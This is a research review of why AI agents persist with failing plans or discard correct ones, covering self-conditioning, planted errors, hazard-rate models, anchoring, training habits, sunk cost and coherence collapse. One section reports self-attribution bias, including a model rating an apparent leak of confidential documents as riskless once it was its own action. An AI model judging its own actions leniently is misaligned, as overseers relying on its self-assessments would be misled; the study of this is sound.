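Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They went through the annotations by hand and picked out those that described an agent repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that this happened in roughly 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (a text-based simulation of household chores), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 20% in GAIA (a set of questions that require web research and other tools). They describe these failures as "similar to self-conditioning".

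These high figures neither support nor contradict the finding that thinking removes the effect. Sinha and colleagues don't report whether thinking models produced the runs, and because nobody altered the histories, the annotations can't establish that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

The categories also cover much more than a rise in the error rate. They include misjudging progress because of one's own earlier output, and noticing a failure but blaming the wrong cause. One annotation describes a shopping agent that kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results in an endless loop. The agent may have carried out every search correctly while persisting with a strategy that could not succeed.

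Another reason not to extend the result for thinking models to agents is that agents often reread their own reasoning, plans and notes. In the running-sum experiment, each turn began without the reasoning from earlier turns. If the models' immunity depended on not seeing that reasoning, agents might not share it.

### A wrong number that stays wrong

An error can also do lasting damage without making any new error more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, a list of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model had to state how many records it had processed so far, copy a code in capital letters, add two numbers and copy a random string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's own answers stayed in its context, and Serval scored each part of an answer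 separately. Serval ran 20 versions of the task on each of two machines.

Without interference, the model never lost count in 8,000 steps on either machine. Serval then added ten to the count in one answer recorded in the model's history, at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and was still ten too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. The sudden jump was visible in the history, and the model could still have counted the records.

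When a reminder of the correct count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The model could therefore use the correct count when it received it. Serval notes that the task asked the model to carry the previous number forward, so the model was partly following instructions.

After the false count, the model kept adding one. Sinha and colleagues score each answer against the previous total, so under their method it would have made no further mistakes. Compared with the true count, all its answers in the period that Serval checked were wrong. Whether errors "compound" in such a run therefore depends on which comparison one uses.

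The model could also lose count without any planted error. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs on both machines, and on one of them 5,072 of the 8,000 answers contained a wrong count. A list of the codes seen so far reduced errors in recognising duplicates, but it also caused counting errors in all 20 runs. The list had a much smaller effect, if any, on copying and adding.

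Serval next tested whether reminders could protect the count from this disruption. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs. It lost count in none when an exact reminder preceded each record, but in 19 when neutral filler of the same length was used instead. A single reminder after the first miscount was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, four recovered and kept the correct count to the end, four recovered but later lost count again, one recovered only briefly, five never recovered, and one had too few steps left to judge. The experimenter supplied the correct number in every case, whereas a working agent would need its own reliable source.

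### How hard tasks imitate self-conditioning

Most studies of agents have only records of ordinary runs. In these records, mistakes could be more common after an earlier mistake even if no mistake influenced another, because difficult tasks produce more mistakes from start to finish.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early coding scaffold that shows how one error can make the next more likely. Its editor checks each code change with a linter, a program that detects faults such as broken syntax. If the linter finds certain faults, the scaffold discards the change, shows the agent the error and prompts it to try again. The records therefore contain runs of failed attempts, from which one can calculate how often an agent succeeds after one failure, after two, and so on.

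Suppose half of all edits are easy, with a 90% chance of success on every attempt, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Earlier failures have no effect on later attempts. These invented numbers produce the following pattern:

| Failed attempts so far | Share of hard edits among those unfinished | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 88% | 38% |
| 2 | 98% | 31% |

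The success rate falls by almost half because the agent has already finished most of the easy edits, so nearly all of those left are hard. A low recovery rate after a failed edit is therefore compatible with self-conditioning, in which failure makes the agent worse, but doesn't demonstrate it.

Yang and colleagues also compared different histories on the same 300 software problems, which avoids this difficulty. With GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, the agent solved 18% of the problems when the scaffold shortened all but the last five observations to one line each, and 15% when it kept the full history. But the shortening removed old output from the environment, not just evidence of the agent's mistakes, and the difference was only nine problems.

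Run length also doesn't show whether one error makes the next more likely. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs by three coding agents on SWE-bench were consistently longer than successful ones and varied more in length. This could be because earlier mistakes led to later ones, or because hard problems take more steps and agents often fail them anyway.

Difficulty can also increase within a single run. In Serval's task, the rate of errors in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% of steps before step 200 to 1.1% after it. But the later steps included codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps before, and the early steps had few or none of these. Among codes that had appeared only 5 or 40 steps before, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it had not become worse at recognising recent duplicates. It also reported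 new codes as duplicates once in the first half and 39 times in the second, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with.

Serval then looked only at steps with no earlier errors. The error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one machine, and similarly on the other. The error counts are small, and Serval chose this analysis after seeing the data. But earlier errors can't explain this rise, because none came before these steps.

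Researchers can rule out differences in difficulty by giving a model the same next step with different histories, as Sinha and colleagues did. Cuadron and Gupta made a similar comparison with coding agents, using faulty and correct code, but the mistakes were in files rather than in the agents' earlier reasoning.

### Does the risk of failure rise during a task?

Researchers have also studied how success declines as tasks get longer. The data come from METR, a research organisation that gives agents tasks and compares the results with how long each task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) summarises an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

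Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need. This is the same model as p^t, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

In Ord's model, an agent that hasn't failed yet faces the same risk of failure at every point in a task. This risk is called the hazard in survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. If the hazard is constant, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks.

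The model predicts that an agent's horizon for 80% success is about 32% of its horizon for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. In METR's paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, a larger gap than the model predicts.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The second inference is weak, because an agent that makes many mistakes but repairs nine out of ten also has a constant hazard if the unrepaired ones occur at a steady rate. METR's researchers read 63 transcripts, including 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. Such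 progress would lengthen the half-life without changing the shape of the curve.

Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the time scale and k determines whether the hazard falls (k below 1), stays constant (k equal to 1) or rises (k above 1). Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, and about 0.37 for people. The Weibull curve fitted the data about as well as the one METR uses. Ord accepted these results in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and concluded that the hazard probably falls during a task rather than staying constant.

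A falling hazard within individual tasks would count against the idea that errors make further errors more likely. But a mixture of tasks can produce a falling hazard even when each task has a constant one, as Ord had already noted in 2025. Suppose an agent's half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. It then completes 58% of tasks that take 30 minutes. If the same constant hazard applied to every task, it would complete 34% of tasks that take an hour, the square of 58%. It instead completes 45%, because most of its successes on longer tasks come from those with the four-hour half-life.

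Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual curves can't settle the matter at all. With suitable differences between tasks, a curve that appears to show a falling hazard is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task. To get further, Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard on a task is a constant z, one run of length t succeeds with probability e^(−zt), and two independent runs both succeed with probability

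e^(−zt) × e^(−zt) = e^(−2zt).

This is also the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. The equality holds for every value of z, so it also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. If the hazard rises within tasks, two successes at length t are as likely as one success at some length shorter than 2t.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data, and it did not clearly indicate a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the test indicated that the hazard does not steadily fall and may rise. The evidence in the newer release was mixed. When the analysis included only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated, the test gave no clear sign of a rise for any of the ten strongest models.

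These results depend on assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that runs of the same task are independent. The paper is also a preprint by a single author who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code. Even a real rise could mean either that earlier errors make later ones more likely or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it. Zhao suggests running agents on shorter and longer portions of the same task and planting errors in some of the runs.

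### A slip in execution and a wrong plan

None of these results directly measures plan persistence. In the running-sum task, the researchers supply the plan one word at a time, and the plan is always right. A model that adds a value incorrectly at turn 60 and then makes more such mistakes is making mistakes in carrying out a correct plan. It isn't sticking with an approach despite evidence against it, because it has no other approach to choose.

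The invoicing agent from the first section, by contrast, would score nearly perfectly on execution, but it is working on the wrong file. Making fewer execution errors would not bring it closer to a repair, because it would still be following the same plan.

The benefit of thinking may not carry over either. A model can check its running total by recalculating it from the words and values in its context. Rereading its context more carefully would not be enough for the invoicing agent, which needs information that isn't there.

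Serval's false count is closer to a wrong premise, since each later answer follows correctly from a wrong number. But the model only had to continue the count, and it received no test result showing that the number was wrong. An experiment on persistence with a plan has to let the agent choose its approach, show it evidence that the approach is failing, and record whether it changes course. The search experiment with matched histories, described in the first section, is closer to this design.

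## Why does an agent hold to its first plan and its own conclusions?

An agent may carry on with a failing plan for several reasons. It may choose the next step that looks best without considering where that step leads. Its first plan may shape all its later ones. It may judge a claim less critically because it made the claim itself. Or it may be reluctant to abandon work it has already done, as people often are.

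All four explanations predict that the invoicing agent will change settings.ini again, so we can't distinguish them by reading a log of its run. Researchers have tested each explanation in controlled experiments, but mostly on short tasks, and no one appears to have compared all four in one experiment.

### Choosing one step at a time

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that agents fail at long tasks because reasoning step by step is not the same as planning. They model an agent as following a greedy rule. In a situation s, the agent gives each available action a a score û(s, a) and takes the action with the highest one:

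π(s) = argmax_a û(s, a).

The score reflects how sensible an action looks at that moment, not what it leads to. Suppose an agent can open a promising file (score 0.9) or search the whole project (score 0.4), and only the search leads to a solution. The agent opens the file because it has the higher score, no matter how valuable the solution is.

Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that whenever a greedy rule prefers one action to another, there is an environment where it earns nothing while a different route earns an arbitrarily large reward. Beam search keeps several partial routes open at once, but it can still discard the best one at the first step if it ranks them by the greedy rule's scores. An agent that simulates even one step ahead and counts the actual rewards can succeed in some environments where every greedy rule fails.

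These proofs show that a greedy agent can fail badly in the worst case, but they don't show that language models are greedy. A model's reasoning may well mention consequences, such as "if the program doesn't use this file, the edit will change nothing", and its choice then depends on more than immediate appeal. Shallow lookahead can also fail badly in the worst case, when the dead end lies just beyond the last simulated step.

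The experiments used questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts joined by named links. For example, to find out where a film's director was born, an agent follows one link from the film to the director and another to the birthplace. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a route to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. They also constructed traps, links that scored well at first but led to a worse result. The table compares four ways of choosing the next link.

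| How the agent chooses | Takes the trap at step 1 | Average step of the first error | Recovers after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next link | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulates several continuations, three steps deep by default, and a language model scores them by comparing them with one another. Each score counts towards the first action of its continuation. The agent takes the best first action and plans again from the new position. On CWQ, one of three sets of questions, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8%.

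In a further test, the researchers chose the first link themselves. All the methods did about equally well after a correct first link, and all of them failed after a trap. This is good evidence that greedy choice causes bad starts, but weaker evidence about plan persistence. Even the agents with lookahead failed after a trap, so recovery may have been impossible from these positions, and an agent that can't recover isn't persisting with a plan. The recovery rates in the table are more relevant, but the methods made their first errors at different points, so some may have faced harder recoveries than others.

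Greedy choice alone also doesn't explain why an agent keeps to an old plan. A greedy agent chooses afresh at each step, so it should switch as soon as new evidence gives another action a higher score. The explanation must also include the effect of the plan in the context, which keeps raising the scores of actions that fit it. For example, clearing the cache looks like a natural next step to the invoicing agent because its context includes the statement that the tax rate comes from settings.ini.

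These experiments mainly used Llama 3 models and GPT-4o, which are fairly old, and training may since have given models much of what these lacked. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, a standard agent completed 61.3% of the tasks, and the same agent with FLARE completed 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% without running simulations. Wang, Wu and colleagues classify this agent as having partial lookahead. Apparently a model can learn to consider consequences within its ordinary reasoning, at least on this benchmark.

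### The pull of the starting plan

Many agents draft a plan, act on it, and revise it after each result. For example, an agent judging whether a financial product is worth buying may first lean towards recommending it because of the advertised return. If a tool then reports large price swings, the agent should reconsider. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such revisions correct a bad first plan.

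Researchers found that an agent's later plans depended on the direction of its first one, even when agents received the same material and the same first result and only the initial plan differed. The dependence weakened when the researchers shortened the record of earlier plans or made its wording neutral, so the effect comes at least partly from text that stays in the agent's context.

Contrary facts often never reached that context because the agents didn't always use the tools that could have supplied them. When the researchers put all the relevant facts into the tool's response, agents corrected the direction of their plans more often. Some of what looks like plan persistence is therefore a failure to search. The first plan may contribute to that failure, though, by determining where the agent looks. The invoicing agent checked settings.ini and the cache because its plan was about settings.ini.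 The tasks in this study began with deliberately misleading material, so the results don't show how strongly a starting plan influences an agent that made a mistake without being misled.

Relying on a starting point is also sensible if an agent knows nothing else. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran a classic test of anchoring, in which people see a number before they estimate a quantity and their estimates move towards it. On Bose's index, 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the estimate moved all the way to it. People score about 0.49. The model gpt-oss-120B scored exactly 0 on general knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. Bose notes that the second result may be rational, because the number was the only information the model had.

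Similarly, an agent at the start of a run has good reason to follow its first plan, because it has no other information. This becomes a bias only if the agent gives the plan the same weight after better evidence arrives. Bose's experiment involved single questions and no plans, so it doesn't show whether agents do this.

### Habits from training

An agent might also keep returning to an approach because training rewarded that approach, whatever its first plan was. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ToolAnchor* using Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions with web search, web browsing and three other tools. They added three tools for describing, locating and searching for things in images, then gave the agent 100 questions that required visual evidence and counted its tool calls.

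| Average calls per question | Tongyi DeepResearch | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 24.2 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| All five original tools | 34.8 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| All three image tools | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Share of calls to image tools | 8% | 26% | 38% |

The comparison with the Qwen model is the most useful because Tongyi DeepResearch is based on a Qwen3 model of the same size. The large difference in how they used the tools therefore probably comes from training. However, the habit is mainly to search a great deal. Tongyi DeepResearch used the tool that describes images about as often as Gemini did, and it neglected the other two tools.

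The researchers also tested whether changing a single decision could rescue a failed run. They took 100 failed runs on text questions and 100 on visual questions. A stronger model chose a step in each run and wrote a different thought and action for it, using only what the agent had known at that point. Tongyi DeepResearch then continued by itself. It solved 9% of the text questions with replacements by Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 4% when it continued from its original decision. On the visual questions, the rate rose from 11% to 23%. Replacements by GPT-5 raised the rates to only 6% and 17%.

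So some of these agents could have succeeded after a different decision. But at least 77% of the runs still failed, and the gain on text questions was only five runs, which could be chance. The replacements also came from a stronger model, so they may have helped by adding better ideas rather than by interrupting a habit.

An agent influenced by its first plan keeps to that plan even if it is unusual, while an agent with a strong habit drifts back to familiar methods and may leave a good plan to do so. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent located a figure in a green hood, searched for the image, dismissed the results as too generic and went back to broad text searches. It had started with the less familiar tools and given them up, so sticking to its first plan can't explain the failure.

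### Does it matter who wrote the text?

The claim that misled the invoicing agent was in its own earlier text. If a user had written that the program takes its tax rate from settings.ini, the agent might have checked the claim. To test this, researchers have to attribute the same content to different authors.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did so with errors in trivial questions, school mathematics and harder mathematics. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

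blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the user makes the error, but in only 28% when the error is in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before they answer. Lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, because the models could correct the same errors when a user made them.

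Appending the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-14B answered correctly in 12% of cases without the word and 87% with it. With thinking switched on, it answered correctly in 84%. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models and traced the difference to training data. In the usual training examples for models without reasoning, the typical response contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical response contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 responses that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

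The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted. The effect looked much smaller for errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these errors into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, so these percentages are a lower bound on how often they had missed an error they could have corrected.

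Besides the apparent author, the two versions also differ in where the model is in its response. It is partway through one when the error is in its own reply, but starts a new one when the error is in a user's message. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to conversational role and makes no claim about authorship. An agent starts a new response after every observation, so it may have a better chance to reconsider than the models in this test did. The blind spot is also separate from self-conditioning, which concerns making new errors rather than correcting an existing one.

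*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to an agent's. Ten models rated software repairs and other actions for correctness or risk. The action appeared either in a user's message in a new conversation or in the model's own earlier turn, followed by a request for the rating. Models tended to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when it was in their own turn. In one extreme case, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, and at 0 after it had apparently leaked them itself.

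With software repairs, the ratings rose more for faulty work than for correct work, which made them less useful for telling the two apart. In new conversations, a correct repair received a higher rating than a faulty one in about 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the repair was in one of the model's own earlier turns, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same response. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias in Claude Sonnet 4. Tsui's results for reasoning models were different, perhaps because rating finished work differs from correcting an error and continuing.

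Several of these comparisons hold the content fixed, but only one of them changes the apparent author and nothing else:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui: error in the user's message or the model's reply | The question and the error | The speaker, and the point at which the model takes over | Models correct far fewer errors in their own reply |
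| Khullar and colleagues: action in a user's message or an earlier model turn | The action | The speaker and the layout of the conversation | Ratings are more favourable in the model's own turn |
| Khullar and colleagues: a sentence that names the author | The code and its place in the conversation | Only the stated author | Average ratings usually differ by less than 0.5 points out of 10 |
| Khullar and colleagues: GPT-5's code rated by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 | The code and the layouts | The model that rates it | Faulty code gains more from the model's own turn when GPT-5 rates it |

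Telling a model that it wrote a text had little effect. The bias appeared when the text was placed where the model's own output would be, and it was usually strongest when the model had actually written the text. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers, but they don't identify how.

This is the best evidence so far that agents judge their own earlier work leniently. However, the experiments measured only ratings and not whether agents then continued, although a favourable rating makes that more likely. They also did not include agents with many turns or compaction. The unsupported summary entries described earlier may appear in a different part of the conversation from where the agent first wrote them, and it is unknown whether the bias persists when they do.

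### Sunk cost

In a 1976 experiment on escalation of commitment, Barry Staw asked some participants to choose which of two company divisions to invest in, while others inherited the choice. He told them how the division had performed, then asked them to divide a second sum between the two. When the division had done badly, participants who had chosen it gave it more than those who had inherited the choice. Staw attributed this to their wish to justify a decision they felt responsible for. Later researchers also pointed to sunk costs, the money or effort already spent on a project, and to the feeling that the project is nearly finished.

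*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* repeats this experiment with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The model played a financial executive who invested $10 million in one of two divisions, learned the results, and then divided another $20 million between them. In half of the trials, a predecessor had already made the first investment. To create a sense of responsibility, Staw had participants write their names on the case materials, while the model was told that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on its judgement.

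| Average amount given to the division that received the first investment | The model had chosen it | A predecessor had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| After bad results | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| After good results | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

After bad results, o4-mini gave slightly less money to a division it had chosen than to one it had inherited, which is the opposite of what Staw found in people. The difference was only about half a million dollars, whereas the division's results accounted for about 89% of the variation in the amounts.

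In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. After bad results, it endorsed none of 500 proposals to invest in the same division again. But it endorsed only 63 of 500 proposals to move the money to the other division, so it seems to have been reluctant to endorse either plan. Its refusals to reinvest are therefore only weak evidence that sunk costs had no influence.

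In the third study, two copies of the model discussed a second investment after bad results. When they were equals who had to decide together, they put more into the failing division in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%). When one decided and the other only advised, this happened in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%). However, the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that the average share given to one division was 0.487 overall, but its group averages of 0.462 and 0.992 imply about 0.73. Those group averages are also identical to the percentages of trials above, so it is unclear what the researchers measured. The 99.2% rate needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

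In the fourth study, the model played a vice-president who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. His stock options were tied to the division, his job was insecure, and he was facing a divorce and a child's tuition bills. The model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in more than 97% of the trials. This is strong escalation, but sunk cost is only one possible reason for it. The character would gain personally if the division recovered, so favouring it may have been in his interest. The researchers compared the result with an even split and did not run a version without the personal pressures.

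Bose also tested gpt-oss-120B for the sunk cost effect. The model read about a failing project, with or without mention of an earlier investment, and decided whether to continue. In people, mentioning the investment raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. In the model, the difference was exactly zero in nine of twelve conditions and at most 1.9 points in the other three. The effect stayed this small whether or not the prompt named the experiment, whether the story was a textbook case or an invented one, and whatever personality the prompt gave the model.

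This consistency is less impressive than it looks, because the stories stated outright that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. If the model follows this advice almost every time, the test can show little about whether past spending influences it. A harder test would use stories in which the better choice is unclear.

### Why stories about spending may not predict what agents do

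The single-model results, taken at face value, suggest that these models have no sunk-cost bias. Yet agents in the locked-folder tests described earlier often kept working long after they had enough evidence to stop. Both findings can be true, because a story about an investment leaves out much of what makes a failing plan hard to abandon.

A story gives the failure and the alternative openly, so the executive sees falling profits and a second division that could use the money. The invoicing agent sees "Expected 107.00, got 100.00" and has to work out that its approach is wrong, then think of another one. A model with no sunk-cost bias could still persist because it hasn't recognised the failure.

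The past investment in a story is also much smaller, consisting of one decision and a few sentences about money, even when the model made the decision itself. In a trajectory, the context can contain dozens of the model's own turns, with reasons for the plan and claims of progress. Khullar and colleagues found that a statement about who wrote something has far less effect than the model's own output in its own turn. Similarly, a sentence about past spending may have far less effect than a record of the model's own work.

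In the refund cases described earlier, agents nearly always judged correctly whether to allow a proposed action, but they succeeded far less often when they had to gather the evidence and act. Testing only their judgement may miss failures that occur during the work.

Models may recognise the experiment too. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* kept Staw's two divisions and the original dates, 1967 and 1972. Bose shows that recognition can greatly change a model's behaviour, using an experiment in which several people give an obviously wrong answer before the participant replies. gpt-oss-120B went along with the group in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment, and in none when it didn't. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no such effect, so recognition can't explain the sunk-cost result. But it may still be a reason for the strong escalation in the loaded role, where the prompt asks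 the model to weigh the trade-offs as a leader "confronting sunk costs".

The comparison with people also has limits in the other direction. A person who keeps putting money into a failing project risks losing more of it, but an agent that uses up all its steps on a failing repair usually loses nothing by trying again, and the scaffold may not let it finish until its tests pass. Another attempt can then be reasonable even if it will probably fail, and an observer would need to rule out this explanation before calling the behavior escalation.

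### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test the four explanations by restarting an agent from the same point in a real run and changing one thing at a time. In the invoicing case, they would wait until the agent had received clear evidence against its plan, such as a log line showing that the program loads its tax rate from a database. They would save the files and the context, restart the agent many times, and count how often it investigated the database within the next five steps.

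| What the researchers change | What stays the same | Explanation that predicts more investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting, the agent predicts the results of three possible actions | The files, the context and the amount of reasoning | Step-by-step choice |
| Neutral text of the same length replaces the agent's plan | The files and all observations | Pull of the starting plan |
| The record appears in a user's message, as the work of another agent | Every word of the plan and the results | Authorship |
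| The log shows that earlier work took three minutes, not three hours | The number of steps and what they produced | Sunk cost |

The authorship test needs a second version, because moving the record also changes the layout of the conversation. The researchers could leave the record in the agent's own turns but use one written by a different model. If only real authorship matters, the agent should investigate more often in this version too.

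A test for sunk cost should change only the recorded time spent on the plan. If it instead compared a run of five failed steps with a run of forty, the longer run would contain more evidence against the plan, which should make the agent more willing to change, and more text in favour of it, which could make the agent less willing. The prompt would also have to state how long future attempts will take, since an agent might otherwise avoid the slow approach just to save time.

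Testing whether an agent persists because of habits from training requires comparing models. Researchers could train one copy of a model on many repairs to settings files, leave another copy unchanged, and remove the plan from both contexts. If the trained copy returns to settings.ini more often than the unchanged copy, the plan cannot explain the difference.

Researchers should also test each change on runs in which the plan is right and the agent has met only a minor setback. If the change makes the agent drop these plans as often as failed ones, it has only made the agent more likely to drop any plan. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in how often the agent drops a plan, researchers would need about 90 restarts per condition and would have to repeat the experiment on many tasks.

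The search experiment with matched histories, described in the first section, covers part of this design. But if agents switch strategy less often after the failed searches, the cause could be the wasted effort, the plan behind the searches, or the presentation of the searches as the agent's own work.

The explanations may also work together. A plan in the context can make actions that fit it look like the best next step, and it may have more influence if the model wrote it. The researchers should therefore test the changes together as well as separately. If removing the plan and changing its author each help, but doing both helps no more than removing the plan, then authorship probably matters because it increases the plan's influence.

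## When is changing course the mistake?

Methods that make agents reconsider failed plans may also make them abandon good ones, and some agents lose correct work even without being prompted to reconsider. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes five runs in which a coding agent wrote the exact fix the software's developers had made and later destroyed it. Such clear cases are rare, and it is unclear how often agents give up a plan that would have worked. The length of a run is a poor guide to whether an agent should change course, because capable agents also take many steps.

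### Reaching the right code and still failing

Kim and colleagues compared 16,758 runs with each task's reference patch, the code change the developers made. The runs combine three scaffolds with seven models, including GPT-5 and several versions of Qwen3. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 software problems in four programming languages. For each failed run, a program checked whether the agent had opened the files that the reference patch changes, seen the relevant functions, and edited them.

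Agents using the SWE-agent scaffold edited at least half of the relevant functions in 914 of their 1,607 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified. In these runs, they found the right place in the code but submitted a patch that failed the tests. For the five stronger models, the share of failed runs like this was 65% to 69%.

Kim and colleagues then sorted the 914 runs by how closely the agent's edits resembled the reference patch and how often it had edited the right files. They classified 39.7% of the runs as coherence collapse, in which an agent reaches the right code but then abandons or breaks its own progress. This takes two forms:

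| What the agent does | Share of the 914 runs | Share in the shortest quarter of runs | Share in the longest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the right file at least three times, but nothing useful remains | 29.1% | 10.5% | 52.9% |
| Writes something close to the reference patch, then overwrites or breaks it | 10.6% | 10–11% | 10–11% |

The first form is more common, but it is weak evidence that agents give up good work. The sorting rule requires three edits that look little like the reference patch, but none of them has to have been right. An agent that tries three wrong repairs gets the same label as one that discards a promising start, so many of these agents may also have been repairing the wrong problem. The rule also helps explain why this form is more common in longer runs, which leave more room for three edits. Kim and colleagues think these agents probably run longer because they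 keep making new attempts, though they can't establish the direction of cause from their data.

The second form, in which agents spoil nearly correct patches, is equally common in short and long runs, so a long context is unlikely to be the main cause. The median gap between the good edit and the one that spoiled it was only six steps.

However, "nearly correct" covers a wide range. Kim and colleagues compared the 97 patches in this group with the reference line by line. Five were identical, 25 were nearly identical, 66 matched in part and one was different. A patch that matches only in part may never have worked. In one run, GPT-5 had to make two changes to a file in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Its first edit matched one of the changes exactly, and a later edit got the other wrong. The agent had only half of a fix after the first edit, but Kim and colleagues count this as a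 good patch that the agent spoiled.

An agent had a complete fix and lost it in five of the study's 914 runs (0.5%). Adding the 25 near matches brings the total to 30 (3.3%).

The labels are fairly reliable. A second researcher labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the program's results, and these labels agreed well with the program's on the broad groups (a kappa of 0.80). In all ten disagreements on these groups, the researcher saw a collapse that the program had missed, so the program may undercount collapses. Small changes to the program's thresholds moved the share of coherence collapse to between 36% and 56%.

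### A correct fix that did not survive

One of the five clear cases involves Django, a framework for building websites. A text field in Django can have a maximum length but doesn't need one. Django attached a length check to every text field, even those without a maximum. The reference patch adds a condition so that Django attaches the check only if a maximum exists.

The agent, based on Qwen3-32B, edited files by quoting a passage and writing new text to replace it. At step 34, it added the same condition as the reference patch, and Kim and colleagues later confirmed that the code then passed the full test suite. At step 48, the agent made the same repair again, but this time it quoted a longer passage and left a neighbouring line out of the replacement. That line stored the field's collation (the rules for sorting and comparing text), and text fields stopped working without it. The patch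 the agent finally submitted contained a script for reproducing the error but no repair.

This agent seems not to have recognised that it had already finished after its first repair. It didn't reject that repair in favour of another approach. Comparing the file with the original version before editing it again would have shown that the condition was already in place.

In another of Kim and colleagues' cases, the agent changed course for a poor reason. GPT-5 had to correct how Django interprets two-digit years in dates. It found the right file and edited it twice, both times with the wrong logic. Its next two edits failed because they quoted text that its earlier edits had changed. It then left the file and submitted a change to an unrelated part of Django. The failed edits showed only that the quoted text was out of date, which rereading the file would have fixed. The agent replanned when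 a retry would have been enough, although its first two attempts give little reason to think another would have succeeded.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examines twelve tasks that needed only a small patch but that none of 19 coding agents had solved. On one of these tasks, too, an agent dropped a correct fix partway through the run. On ten others, the best agents put the repair at the wrong level of the program, usually where the symptom appeared instead of where it originated. Sticking more firmly to their plans would not have helped these agents. The remaining task required specialist knowledge of a typesetting system.

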